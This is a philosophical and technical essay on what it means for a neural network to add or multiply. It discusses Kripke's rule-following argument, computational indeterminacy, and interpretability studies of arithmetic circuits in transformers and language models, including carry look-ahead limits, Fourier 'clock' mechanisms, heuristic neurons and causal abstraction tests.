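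Kripke objected that a person's dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. He defined another function, skaddition, which gives the sum when the numbers are small enough for us to be disposed to add them, and 5 otherwise. Our dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition. A defender of the dispositional account might appeal to what we would say with longer lives and bigger brains. Kripke answered that nobody knows what someone with so much extra brain matter would say, and that she might go insane or start following a rule like quus. If the defender instead supposes that she would carry out her intention to add, he assumes what he was supposed to explain.

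Errors are a second difficulty. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say that she means addition and makes mistakes. But if she means whatever function her dispositions fit, she means a different function and has made no mistakes. Kripke thought this pointed to a more basic problem, which is that what someone means by "plus" determines what she ought to answer, while a disposition is only a fact about what she would answer.

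Several philosophers, including Paul Horwich and Hannah Ginsborg, have defended dispositional accounts of meaning. A dispositional account of capabilities is easier to defend, because an evaluator who says that a network can add has already chosen the standard, the correct sum. The network's dispositions only have to meet that standard, whereas in a theory of meaning they would have to supply it. The finitude objection also has less force, because a claim about ten-digit numbers covers only 10²⁰ pairs. The objection does count against the claim that a network adds all whole numbers, since some numbers won't fit in its context window. The problem of errors remains, because a system that can add may still sometimes make mistakes.

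Others reply that addition is a simpler hypothesis than quus. This doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who asked for a fact rather than the best guess. A tester, however, wants the best guess and can reasonably prefer a simple hypothesis. But which hypothesis is simplest depends on how one measures simplicity. Addition may be simple to define but hard for a particular kind of network to carry out.

The solution Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein relies on other people. We can say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, point out that a speaker's community keeps correcting her, whereas a language model is tested only on a benchmark's fixed set of cases. They add that a community's practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't show what capacity produces them.

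In one experiment, the researchers gave language models a rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every intermediate state and then the total. One model, Qwen3-32B, got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote the correct sequence of states for only 24 of those 90. The written steps may not be the ones the model used internally, so the result doesn't show which procedure produced the totals. It does show that a correct total is poor evidence that a model has followed the rule it was given.

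### Machines that break down

Kripke argued in a 1984 lecture that his problem applies to machines too, and that pointing to the program a machine runs doesn't settle which function it computes. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes the lecture. A program is abstract, while the machine that runs it is a physical object that sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down. The machine's actual outputs therefore don't fit multiplication, for example, for every pair of numbers. Even its correct outputs also fit other functions, such as one Burgess calls "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero above it. If nobody ever enters numbers that large, nobody can tell from the machine's record which of the two it computes.

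Kripke argued that an object malfunctions only in relation to a program it is supposed to run, which Burgess considers the crucial point of the whole argument. Kripke was replying to the obvious answer that the machine multiplies because it would give the product if it didn't malfunction. Suppose that a worn gear makes an old cash register give 11 for 7 + 5. The register is malfunctioning if we consider it an adder but working perfectly if we consider it a machine for producing exactly this output, and the gears are the same in both cases. With a real register, we can rely on what its designer intended, but Kripke imagined a machine that fell from the sky, which would have no designer to ask.

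Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defends the usual definition of computing a function and argues that it can answer Kripke without circularity. One way to avoid circularity is to describe normal operation in purely physical terms. An engineer could specify a temperature range and unworn gears without mentioning sums, then ask what the register would output under those conditions. This seems good enough for most purposes if she states the conditions, but it doesn't explain why unworn gears should count as normal. A later paper, *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, still treats Kripke's problem as open and suggests that without a solution we may never know exactly what computers are.

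A trained network is only partly designed, because engineers wrote the code that runs it but nobody chose its weights one by one. If a faulty chip alters a weight during a calculation, the computer has malfunctioned, since it no longer follows the code with the original weights. If the original weights themselves produce a wrong sum, the computer has not malfunctioned in this sense.

The code and weights also determine the network's output, or the probability of each output, for every input it can accept. So there is a fact about which sums a network would get right, even if nobody can work it out by reading billions of weights. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* similarly notes that a language model always follows some complex rule, and that the difficult question is when that rule reduces to a simple one such as addition.

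### An adder that sees only two columns

One can answer such a question by examining a procedure, as a much simpler machine illustrates. The two-column adder is an invented example, less complicated than the addition circuits researchers have found in trained networks. It works out each digit of the total separately, using only the two columns to the right to decide whether a column receives a carry.

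When people add by the school method, a column always passes on a carry if its digits sum to 10 or more, and never does if they sum to 8 or less. If they sum to exactly 9, the column passes on a carry only when it receives one from the column to its right. To work out whether a column receives a carry, the two-column adder applies these rules to the column immediately to its right. If that column sums to 9, the adder checks the next one, and if that also sums to 9, it adds no carry.

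In 5555 + 4445, the units column sums to 10 and each of the other three columns sums to 9. The adder gets the last three digits right because the units column is close enough for it to detect the carry. For the thousands digit, it checks only the next two columns to the right, which both sum to 9, so it adds no carry and writes 9. It misses the carry again one place further left, where it writes nothing instead of 1. Its answer is 9000 instead of 10,000.

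How often does this happen? If every digit is drawn at random from 0 to 9, there are 100 equally likely pairs of digits in a column. Ten of them sum to 9, and 45 sum to 10 or more. The adder goes wrong whenever a column that sums to 10 or more has two columns that sum to 9 immediately to its left, and in no other case. For any three neighbouring columns, the probability of that pattern is

0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045

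A four-digit sum contains two groups of three neighbouring columns. They can't both have the pattern, because the tens column would have to sum to 9 in one and to at least 10 in the other. The error rate is therefore 2 × 0.0045, or 0.9%. The probability of 100 correct answers on 100 random four-digit tests is 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 40%.

A sum of two n-digit numbers has n − 2 such groups. If we treat the groups as independent, the error rate is 1 − 0.9955ⁿ⁻², or 19.5% for fifty-digit numbers. The groups overlap, so they aren't quite independent, and the exact figure is 19.6%.

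| Digits in each number | Sums the adder gets wrong | Chance that 100 random tests miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 100% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 40% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 19.6% | less than one in a billion |

The two-column adder is always right for whole numbers from 0 to 99, so it does add over that range. Discovering how it works wouldn't change that. The claim that it adds four-digit numbers is false, but a tester who tried 100 random sums would have a 40% chance of finding no errors.

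Suppose that those 100 tests have all come out right, and an engineer then opens the machine. She finds that each digit of the answer depends only on its own column and the two columns to the right. She doesn't need to know what the machine does with those digits. She can compare two sums:

5554 + 4445 = 9999

5555 + 4445 = 10,000

The two sums have the same digits in the thousands, hundreds and tens columns, so the machine must write the same thousands digit in both answers. The correct digits are 9 and 0, so it will get at least one of the sums wrong.

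Her finding about the machine's connections refutes the claim that it adds four-digit numbers, even though nobody has seen it make a mistake. Appealing to multiple realizability doesn't rescue the claim, because none of the many algorithms that could run on these connections could add all four-digit numbers.

A tester could have found the fault without opening the machine by trying a long chain of carries. The contest for the smallest addition network includes such cases among its checks. Random problems alone could miss this kind of fault. An adder that looked only three columns to the right would get about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right, which is above the contest's 99% threshold. But a tester has to suspect a fault to choose the right cases. Trying every case soon becomes impossible, since testing all pairs of ten-digit numbers would take about 3,200 years even at a billion sums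 per second.

Looking inside can also support a capability claim. Suppose the engineer finds a different machine, with identical columns that each pass their carry directly to the next. A column can receive 100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry, so there are 200 cases to check. If the column handles all of them correctly, the machine must correctly compute every sum it has room for, because the units column produces the right digit and passes the right carry to the tens column, which does the same for the next column, and so on.

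Teachers similarly use evidence about procedure when they ask children to show their working. A child who uses the right method but makes a slip may understand multiplication better than her score suggests. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* argues that exam scores are poor evidence that a system follows a rule, and that a mechanistic analysis could be better. The post also stresses how difficult such an analysis is for large language models.

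The engineer doesn't know for certain that the connections won't change tomorrow, but she doesn't need to know that to make a claim about what the machine can do now.

### When one circuit computes two functions

The engineer's argument also assumes that she knows which physical states stand for which digits. The same physical behaviour in a computer can often count as computing more than one function, which philosophers call the indeterminacy of computation. Their usual example is a logic gate, a small circuit that combines two signals into one. Suppose a gate produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high.

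| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

Suppose a logic gate outputs a high voltage when both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. If high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes AND. If low voltage stands for 1, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Measuring the voltages more carefully won't show which is correct. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, conclude that except in special cases, a physical system's behaviour leaves open which function it computes. They therefore advise care when explaining what a neural system does by naming a function.

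Addition has the same problem. Take a binary circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 15, using four signals for each number and five for the total. If we swap the meanings of high and low for every signal, an input that represented n now represents 15 − n, and an output that represented t now represents 31 − t. The signals we read as 3 + 4 = 7 now represent inputs of 12 and 11 and an output of 24. Under this reading, the circuit always gives the sum plus 1.

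*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* distinguishes this from a second problem, which concerns how to group physical states. Suppose that high voltage always stands for 1, and that a gate gives a middling voltage when only one input is high. The gate computes AND if we group middling outputs with low ones, and OR if we group them with high ones.

*Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* accepts that we can interpret the device in the AND/OR example as either kind of gate, but holds that its computational description is determinate once we have specified how it responds to different voltages. This may be right if a computational description needs only the pattern of voltages. But a claim that a device can add is about numbers, so it also needs someone to specify which signals represent which numbers.

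The way people read and write numerals mostly settles how to interpret a chatbot's answers to sums. If it answers 9000 to 5555 + 4445, nobody will defend the claim that it adds by giving "9000" a new meaning. There is more room for disagreement about what its internal states represent. Researchers who say that some pattern of activity represents a carry have to justify that reading, and a mistake could lead them to ascribe the wrong algorithm to the network. But if they know exactly how the network turns written questions into written answers, they can predict a wrong total without deciding what any state in between represents.

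### Purpose, use and training

How people use a circuit can favour one description of it over another. Suppose the gate controls a bank vault that opens on a high voltage, and each input goes high when someone turns a key. The vault opens only if both keys are turned, so it is natural to say that the gate computes AND. Now suppose the same gate is in a fire alarm with two smoke detectors. Each detector sends a low voltage when it senses smoke, and a low output sets off the alarm. Smoke at either detector is enough, so it is natural to say that the gate computes OR.

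*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* is about what determines a system's computational identity when it computes several functions at once. A teleofunction is, roughly, what something is for. Alarms and vaults have purposes that are easy to identify because people designed them. Burgess doubts that nature provides purposes of this kind. A designer intended the Jarvik artificial heart to pump blood, but Burgess thinks that if natural hearts are products of evolution, we can say only that they pump blood.

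A network's training objective seems a good candidate for its purpose, but more than one function can satisfy it equally well. Bikić and Mukherjee (2024) go as far as to say in *Pragmatist Intelligence* that approximating the target function becomes the network's actual goal, while solving the problem people have in mind is a side effect. But the objective scores the network only on its training examples. Suppose developers train a network on sums of numbers with up to four digits. A network that computes addition and one that gives 5 whenever a number has more than four digits could both get a perfect training score.

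The developers wanted a network that adds, which gives us a reason to call a wrong five-digit total an error but doesn't make the total right. Similarly, the designer of the two-column adder may have meant it to add numbers of any length, but a fault in the design makes it give 9000 for 5555 + 4445 even when every part works.

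## What has been found inside networks that do arithmetic

Researchers have examined the insides of many networks that do arithmetic, from single-layer models to general-purpose language models. The procedures they report imply different things about the function a network computes. Some are unfamiliar but exact over a known range of numbers. Others, like the two-column adder, must fail on certain sums, and anyone who knows the procedure can work out which ones.

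### Adding by turning a circle

Modular addition goes back to 0 whenever it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. For example, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to do this. The network used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities to turn addition into rotation about a circle, according to the summary in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*. Interpretability researchers call this method the clock.

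Rotation can add numbers modulo 7 if the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart. The number 5 is then at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Turning through both angles gives 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. A full turn ends where it began, so the result is the remainder when 5 + 4 is divided by 7.

A network can represent each angle by its cosine and sine. It can then get the cosine of the combined angle from a standard identity:

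cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 5 and 4 this is (−0.223 × −0.901) − (−0.975 × −0.434), or about −0.22, the cosine of 102.9°. A similar identity gives the sine, and together they identify the point for 2.

With a larger modulus, such as 101, neighbouring numbers are less than 4° apart, and a small inaccuracy could produce the wrong answer. The network avoids this by repeating the calculation on other circles, where every angle is multiplied by some whole number. Multiplying by 40, for example, puts neighbours about 143° apart. Numbers that are close together on one circle are far apart on another, so only the right total fits well on all of them.

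A variant known as the pizza starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoints for 5 and 4, for 0 and 2, for 3 and 6, and for 1 with itself all lie on one line through the centre, and each of these pairs adds up to 2 modulo 7. Each of the seven possible totals has its own line, so the line identifies the total. If two points are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint falls close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart, so this method also benefits from more than one circle.

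Finding either algorithm in a network does not refute the claim that it adds modulo 7, because both algorithms give the right total for every pair. Looking inside the network explains how it adds, but researchers can find out whether it does by testing all 49 pairs, or all 10,201 pairs for addition modulo 101. Ordinary addition is much harder to test this way, because numbers of up to five digits already form 10 billion pairs.

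### Carries that come from too far away

The one-layer transformer that Quirke and Barez studied learned five-digit addition from about 1.8 million of those pairs. It has three attention heads, which run in parallel. For a digit in the middle of the answer, each head handles a different column. One computes the last digit of the sum in that digit's own column. Another determines whether the next column to the right produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither. The third determines whether the column to the right of that one produces a carry.

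These results can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways. Quirke and Barez think that the network's MLP has memorised the right digit for each combination, though they did not test this directly. They did test the heads, disabling each one by replacing its output with its average output. Disabling the head that adds the column's own digits raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) from 0.05 to 3.7 on sums without carries. Disabling either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

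For the middle digits, the trained network follows the two-column adder's rule. Quirke and Barez used their analysis to predict that the network would struggle with sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry from the units passes through two columns that each sum to 9, and tests confirmed this. The mechanism therefore contradicts the claim that the network adds five-digit numbers, and the researchers could use it to work out where to look for errors. The network still adds correctly when carries pass through fewer columns.

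The network's exact output is less certain. By the published algorithm for the middle digits, 555 + 446 should produce 0001 instead of 1001. But *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives the one-layer network's answer as 0901, which is what an adder would produce if it checked only one column to the right for a carry. The claim fails on either account, but predicting the specific wrong answer requires knowing which account is correct.

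The follow-up paper also shows how to fix the fault. Giving a one-layer network more examples with long carries sped up training but didn't reduce the final loss, while adding a second layer did reduce it. Of the 46 networks with two or three layers, trained on data containing many long carries, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test questions. They included adders, subtractors and networks that did both.

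The researchers derived an exact left-to-right algorithm from the accurate networks. It first labels each column by whether it produces a carry: 1 if its digits sum to 10 or more, 0 if they sum to 8 or less, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9. The units column is never uncertain, because it can't receive a carry. The algorithm then replaces each U with the label of the column to its right, and repeats this until no U remains.

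For 5555 + 4445, the labels from left to right are U, U, U, 1. The 1 makes every U column carry too, so the answer begins with 1. For 5554 + 4445, the labels are U, U, U, 0, and no column carries. The two-column adder couldn't distinguish these sums at the front because it didn't check columns far enough to the right.

Quirke and colleagues looked for the parts this algorithm needs in the 27 networks that could add accurately, and found all of them in every network. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of the 152 components they had mapped and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but lost all of it when they kept a random 48 instead. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of work in other two-layer networks, where the first layer mostly adds digits in the same position and the second handles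 carries.

These findings support the claim that the accurate networks add numbers of the length they were trained on. They are especially useful for long carries, which random tests rarely include. In ten-digit addition, the longest carries appear in about 3 of every 10,000 random questions. But the findings don't prove the claim, because the 48 components didn't reproduce all of the network's accuracy.

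### One column of look-ahead

Language models learn arithmetic from text that is mostly about other things, and probably few of their training examples were chosen for long carries. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied how far ahead Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B look when adding numbers. These small models, from 2023 and 2024, had to give the total directly, without writing out any steps.

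Baeumel and colleagues studied Mistral and Gemma, which write one digit at a time, using probes, simple classifiers for reading a particular piece of information from a network's internal state. Just before the models wrote the first digit of a three-digit total, a probe could identify that digit with high accuracy. A probe for the last digit was right less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing, and probes for the middle digit did better than those for the last. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that the models use the column one place to the right to predict the carry, and guess when that column leaves it uncertain.

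In 147 + 255, the tens column sums to 9. Whether the total begins with 3 or 4 depends on the units, which a model with such a short look-ahead does not use. To test this, the researchers prepared five sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carrying. The first digit was often wrong in the two sets where the tens summed to 9. One of these contained sums such as 246 + 155 = 401, where the units produce a carry, and the other contained sums such as 256 + 142 = 398, where they do not.

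The rule fits the models' overall accuracy less closely than the paper suggests. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model following the rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, which is close to what they measured. But they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when about 10% of random columns sum to 9. A model that guessed in those cases would be right half the time, so its overall accuracy would be about 95%. Mistral scored 94.6%, or 97.5% with an example in the prompt, and Gemma scored 97.1% and 98.0%. Gemma must have got at least about 70% of the uncertain cases right, so it seems to have had some information about the units.

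The rule also predicts that adding more numbers at once will be harder. When a model adds four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, and the neighbouring column leaves the carry uncertain whenever that column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens in 30% of random columns. Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as predicted when there were more numbers to add. Llama-3, which can write three digits as a single token, made errors in carrying from one token to the next. In 111,382 + 111,634, for example, the carry into the first group of three digits starts in the tens column, beyond the model's look-ahead.

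A model that strictly followed this rule would get some three-digit sums wrong, and even some two-digit ones, such as 45 + 55, where a carry has to pass through a column that sums to 9. The models' wrong answers alone would contradict the claim. The study adds evidence that many of these errors have a common cause. The result applies only to direct answers, and Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger models look further ahead.

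### Many small rules and one total

A network may also have no single procedure of the kind a textbook would describe. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that four language models (two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than running a robust algorithm or memorising all the answers.

To find the parts that matter, researchers ran a model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced a single component's activity with its activity on a different problem. They used the effects of these swaps to select a circuit, which accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the problems it had answered correctly. In the later layers of Llama 3 8B, only about 200 neurons per layer were needed, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons.

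Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens for those numbers. Others respond when a number is even, when it falls within some range, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

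An invented example shows how rules like these could yield an exact total. Suppose that a network has to add 47 and 85, and that three rules apply:

- The total is between 125 and 139, so each number in that range gets 2 points.
- Both numbers are odd, so each even total gets 1 point.
- The last digits are 7 and 5, so each total that leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 gets 1 point.

Only 132 satisfies all three, and it gets 4 points, while no other number gets more than 3. But if the second rule fails to respond to this pair, 132 drops to 3 points and ties with 127 and 137. Each rule contributes a little, and the answer is right as long as the correct number has the highest score.

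Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's mistakes resemble this kind of failure. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right, so a shortage of rules wasn't the cause. On those problems, the rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support, because some didn't respond when they should have or favoured the right token too weakly. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so the others often made up for the loss.

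Finding that a network uses a bag of heuristics doesn't refute the claim that it adds. Even if explaining the bag takes one of Marr's Type 2 theories, it can add exactly as long as the correct total always gets the highest score. Haiku's two paths are a smaller combination of this kind, and they don't refute the claim for two-digit numbers if the rough estimate is always close enough. For Llama 3 8B, the claim is false if it covers every sum in the tested range, because the model gets some of them wrong. The mechanism also gives a reason to limit the claim to that range, which went up to 1,000. A rule that favours totals between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a total of 40,000, unless the network can apply it to parts of longer numbers.

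The rules carry over to other ways of presenting a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* compared sums written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code in three Llama 3 models. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats, with the greatest overlap at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction.

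This suggests that a model which fails a word problem may still have the neurons it uses to add. The rest of the model could use the transplanted activity. But activity in these late neurons already favours a particular answer, so the transplant may have supplied the total. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could have found the total from the words alone.

### Sums, weekdays and months

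In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate around a circle of twelve months, as one might expect. The same group of neurons does the addition for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

The group has only 28 neurons, all in the network's eighteenth layer. They represent totals by positions on several circles, as the clock algorithm does, but the circles repeat after 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than months or weekdays. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from the interpretability company where much of the team works, sets out the sum 6 + 8 as several smaller ones:

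| Circle | 6 becomes | 8 becomes | Position of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These positions fit 4, 14, 24 and every other number that ends in 4. The larger circles narrow the choice to 14. In principle, the larger circles could identify the number without the smaller ones, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100, while on the circle of 2 they are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the two neurons for odd and even totals, the model put more probability on the numbers next to the correct one.

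To check that the model uses these totals, the researchers copied part of its internal state from one question to another. The model answered a question about months with February when given the state from "6 + 8 =". When given the state from a question about months, it completed an unrelated sum with the expected total, such as 14, or with that total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Disabling the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%.

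The extra 100 arises because every period on the list divides 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. On their own, these neurons compute addition modulo 100, and something else in the network has to determine whether the total is over 100. Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed some neurons with longer periods, since the drop to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers. Finding only the 28 neurons therefore wouldn't show that the model gives 14 for 60 + 54.

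The model often fails on questions about months, such as "What month is twenty months after October?" When the researchers copied its internal state from months questions it had got wrong into ordinary sums, the correct total (30 in this example) still appeared in 63% of trials. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month, so its wrong answers aren't evidence against the claim that it adds. However, the model also gets about 5% of ordinary sums wrong, so the claim isn't true of every pair of numbers up to 100.

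### Where the accounts of Llama disagree

The studies of Llama describe rather different mechanisms. Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of important neurons across sixteen layers, each with its own rule, while Feucht and colleagues found an organised group of 28 in one layer. Part of the difference is in how the studies describe neurons. In the first account, a neuron that responds to totals ending in 4 is one of many heuristics, while in the second it helps to mark a position on the circle of 10. The studies also used different versions of the model, different ranges of numbers and different ways of choosing neurons.

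Researchers also disagree about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues regard them as one part of a mechanism that includes many other rules. Feucht and colleagues present them as the basis of a general method of adding, in which the neurons for each circle jointly point to the right position. Their own experiments do not rule out Nikankin and colleagues' view. To change the model's answers by moving its state around the circles, they had to apply a push ten times as strong as the natural signal, and they say that the circles alone may not override later processing in the network. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

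The limited look-ahead that Baeumel and colleagues reported is easier to reconcile with either account, because it concerned carries between two tokens. Llama 3 writes totals below 1,000 as one token, and the other two studies used only such totals. A network could add well within a token and still make mistakes when carrying between tokens. The claim that it adds would then have to be limited to short numbers, whichever account of its neurons is right.

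### Why multiplication is harder to learn

In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen one-digit products. Four are in its own column, and the other six can affect it through carries. A network that writes its answer from left to right has to combine all ten before writing the digit, whereas in addition each column contributes only one pair of digits.

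*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces the difficulty to long-range dependencies between digits. The researchers examined a transformer that had learned to multiply through implicit chain of thought, a method of training a network to carry out intermediate steps internally rather than write them down. It had learned to combine the distant digits needed for each part of the answer. They argue that standard next-token training doesn't encourage a transformer to learn these connections.

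On this account, the claim that an ordinarily trained transformer multiplies is false because its answers are wrong, and the study of its mechanism helps explain why they are. For the specially trained network, the findings support the claim at the length it learned and show that its architecture can carry out the calculation. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, reports further evidence that capacity isn't the obstacle at a fixed length. Luyu Qiu and colleagues had raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by changing its training, including reversing the order of the digits in the answer.

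Wei nevertheless disputes the diagnosis. He accepts that a transformer reading two numbers as a line of digits faces long-range dependencies, but argues that this arrangement causes them, not multiplication itself. He places the products of the individual binary digits on a grid, where each step involves only neighbouring cells. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the products in each column, starting from the right, add up to 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Carrying each 2 as a 1 into the next column gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is 100011, or 35, when written in the usual order.

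Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a network that repeatedly applies one rule to every cell and its neighbours, to carry out these steps. It has 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. It multiplied every test pair correctly, up to numbers of 4,096 binary digits, although Wei tested only 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths. Transformers given the same grid learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed on larger grids when they had to apply the steps repeatedly.

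The network has a good deal of help in this comparison. The grid already contains the products of the individual digits, so the automaton only has to line them up, add them and carry. It was also trained on the correct next step from many intermediate states, whereas a transformer that learns from questions and answers has to discover the steps. Wei's result therefore shows that a network can learn a local rule for long multiplication and apply it reliably, but not that ordinary training would lead a network to find such a rule.

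The claim that the automaton multiplies can be checked in the same way as the adder with identical columns. Under the correct rule, no cell ever holds a number larger than 3, so a finite list of neighbourhoods covers numbers of every length that fits on the grid.

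## How securely an algorithm can be read off a network

To refute the claim that a network adds, a mechanistic finding must be right about how the network works. Researchers can't observe an algorithm directly. They record thousands of numbers changing from layer to layer, then have to argue that some of them act as a carry or a running total. Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network's internal states play the roles of the variables in a proposed algorithm.

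### Swapping states between two sums

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explained the test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. It has four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm. The network might first work out an intermediate total, x + y, and then add z.
2. Map the algorithm's variables to internal states. The intermediate total, for example, might be in a particular group of neurons in one layer.
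3. Run the network on one sum and record the state of those neurons. Then run it on another sum, but overwrite their state with the recorded one.
4. Check whether the output is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Their example takes the network's state from its run on 4 + 5 + 6 and puts it into its run on 1 + 2 + 3. In the algorithm, this replaces the intermediate total 1 + 2 = 3 with 4 + 5 = 9. The final step still adds the third number of the original sum, 3, so the network should output 12 instead of 6.

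This particular swap can't show which two numbers the network added first. If the neurons held y + z, the answer would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12, and x + z would give 12 too. Taking the state from 4 + 6 + 9 separates the possibilities:

| What the neurons hold | Answer to 1 + 2 + 3 after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 |
| x + z | 4 + 9 + 2 = 15 |
| y + z | 6 + 9 + 1 = 16 |
| x + y + z | 19 |
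| nothing that affects the answer | 6 |

The last row covers neurons that the rest of the network ignores, even if a probe can read x + y from them.

If each number can be anything from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 sums and a million ways to pair a sum to run with a sum to take the state from. The algorithm fits perfectly only if every swap gives the predicted answer. Researchers usually test a sample of swaps and report the proportion that give the predicted answer, called interchange intervention accuracy (swap accuracy, for short).

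Networks often spread a quantity over many neurons, so copying whole neurons' activities from one run to another may not work. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activities represents x + y, and the difference represents something else. The activities are 2 and 1 in the first run and 7 and 3 in the second. To transfer only the total from the second run to the first, a researcher must set the activities to 5.5 and 4.5, which sum to 10 and still differ by 1. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that automatically searches for combinations of activities like this sum. It rotates the space of the neurons' activities until the effects of swapping values along some of the new axes match the algorithm as closely as possible.

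Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this method to the three-number sum. They trained GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, until it added any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. In the first four layers, the three numbers were separate, and by layer 11 only the full total fitted. In between, x + y fitted better than the other two intermediate totals, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and can't use z when it reaches y. But all three intermediate totals fitted only partly, and the researchers concluded that the network holds different quantities for different sums. Only an algorithm that adds all three numbers at once fitted perfectly at every layer, and the researchers call it trivial because it has no intermediate steps.

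### Too many explanations for four inputs

Even an explanation that fits a network perfectly may not identify its algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check nearly every possible explanation. One network computed XOR, which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

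The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. In one approach, the researchers looked for circuits that still computed XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. In the other approach, they started from two candidate algorithms and used state swaps to look for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

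The problem got worse in larger networks. As the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but say that someone would have to show why.

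The swap test did rule out most candidates. For another XOR network, only 4 of 56 logical formulas for XOR had a perfect mapping. All 56 give the right answer for all four inputs, so the choice between them doesn't affect the capability claim.

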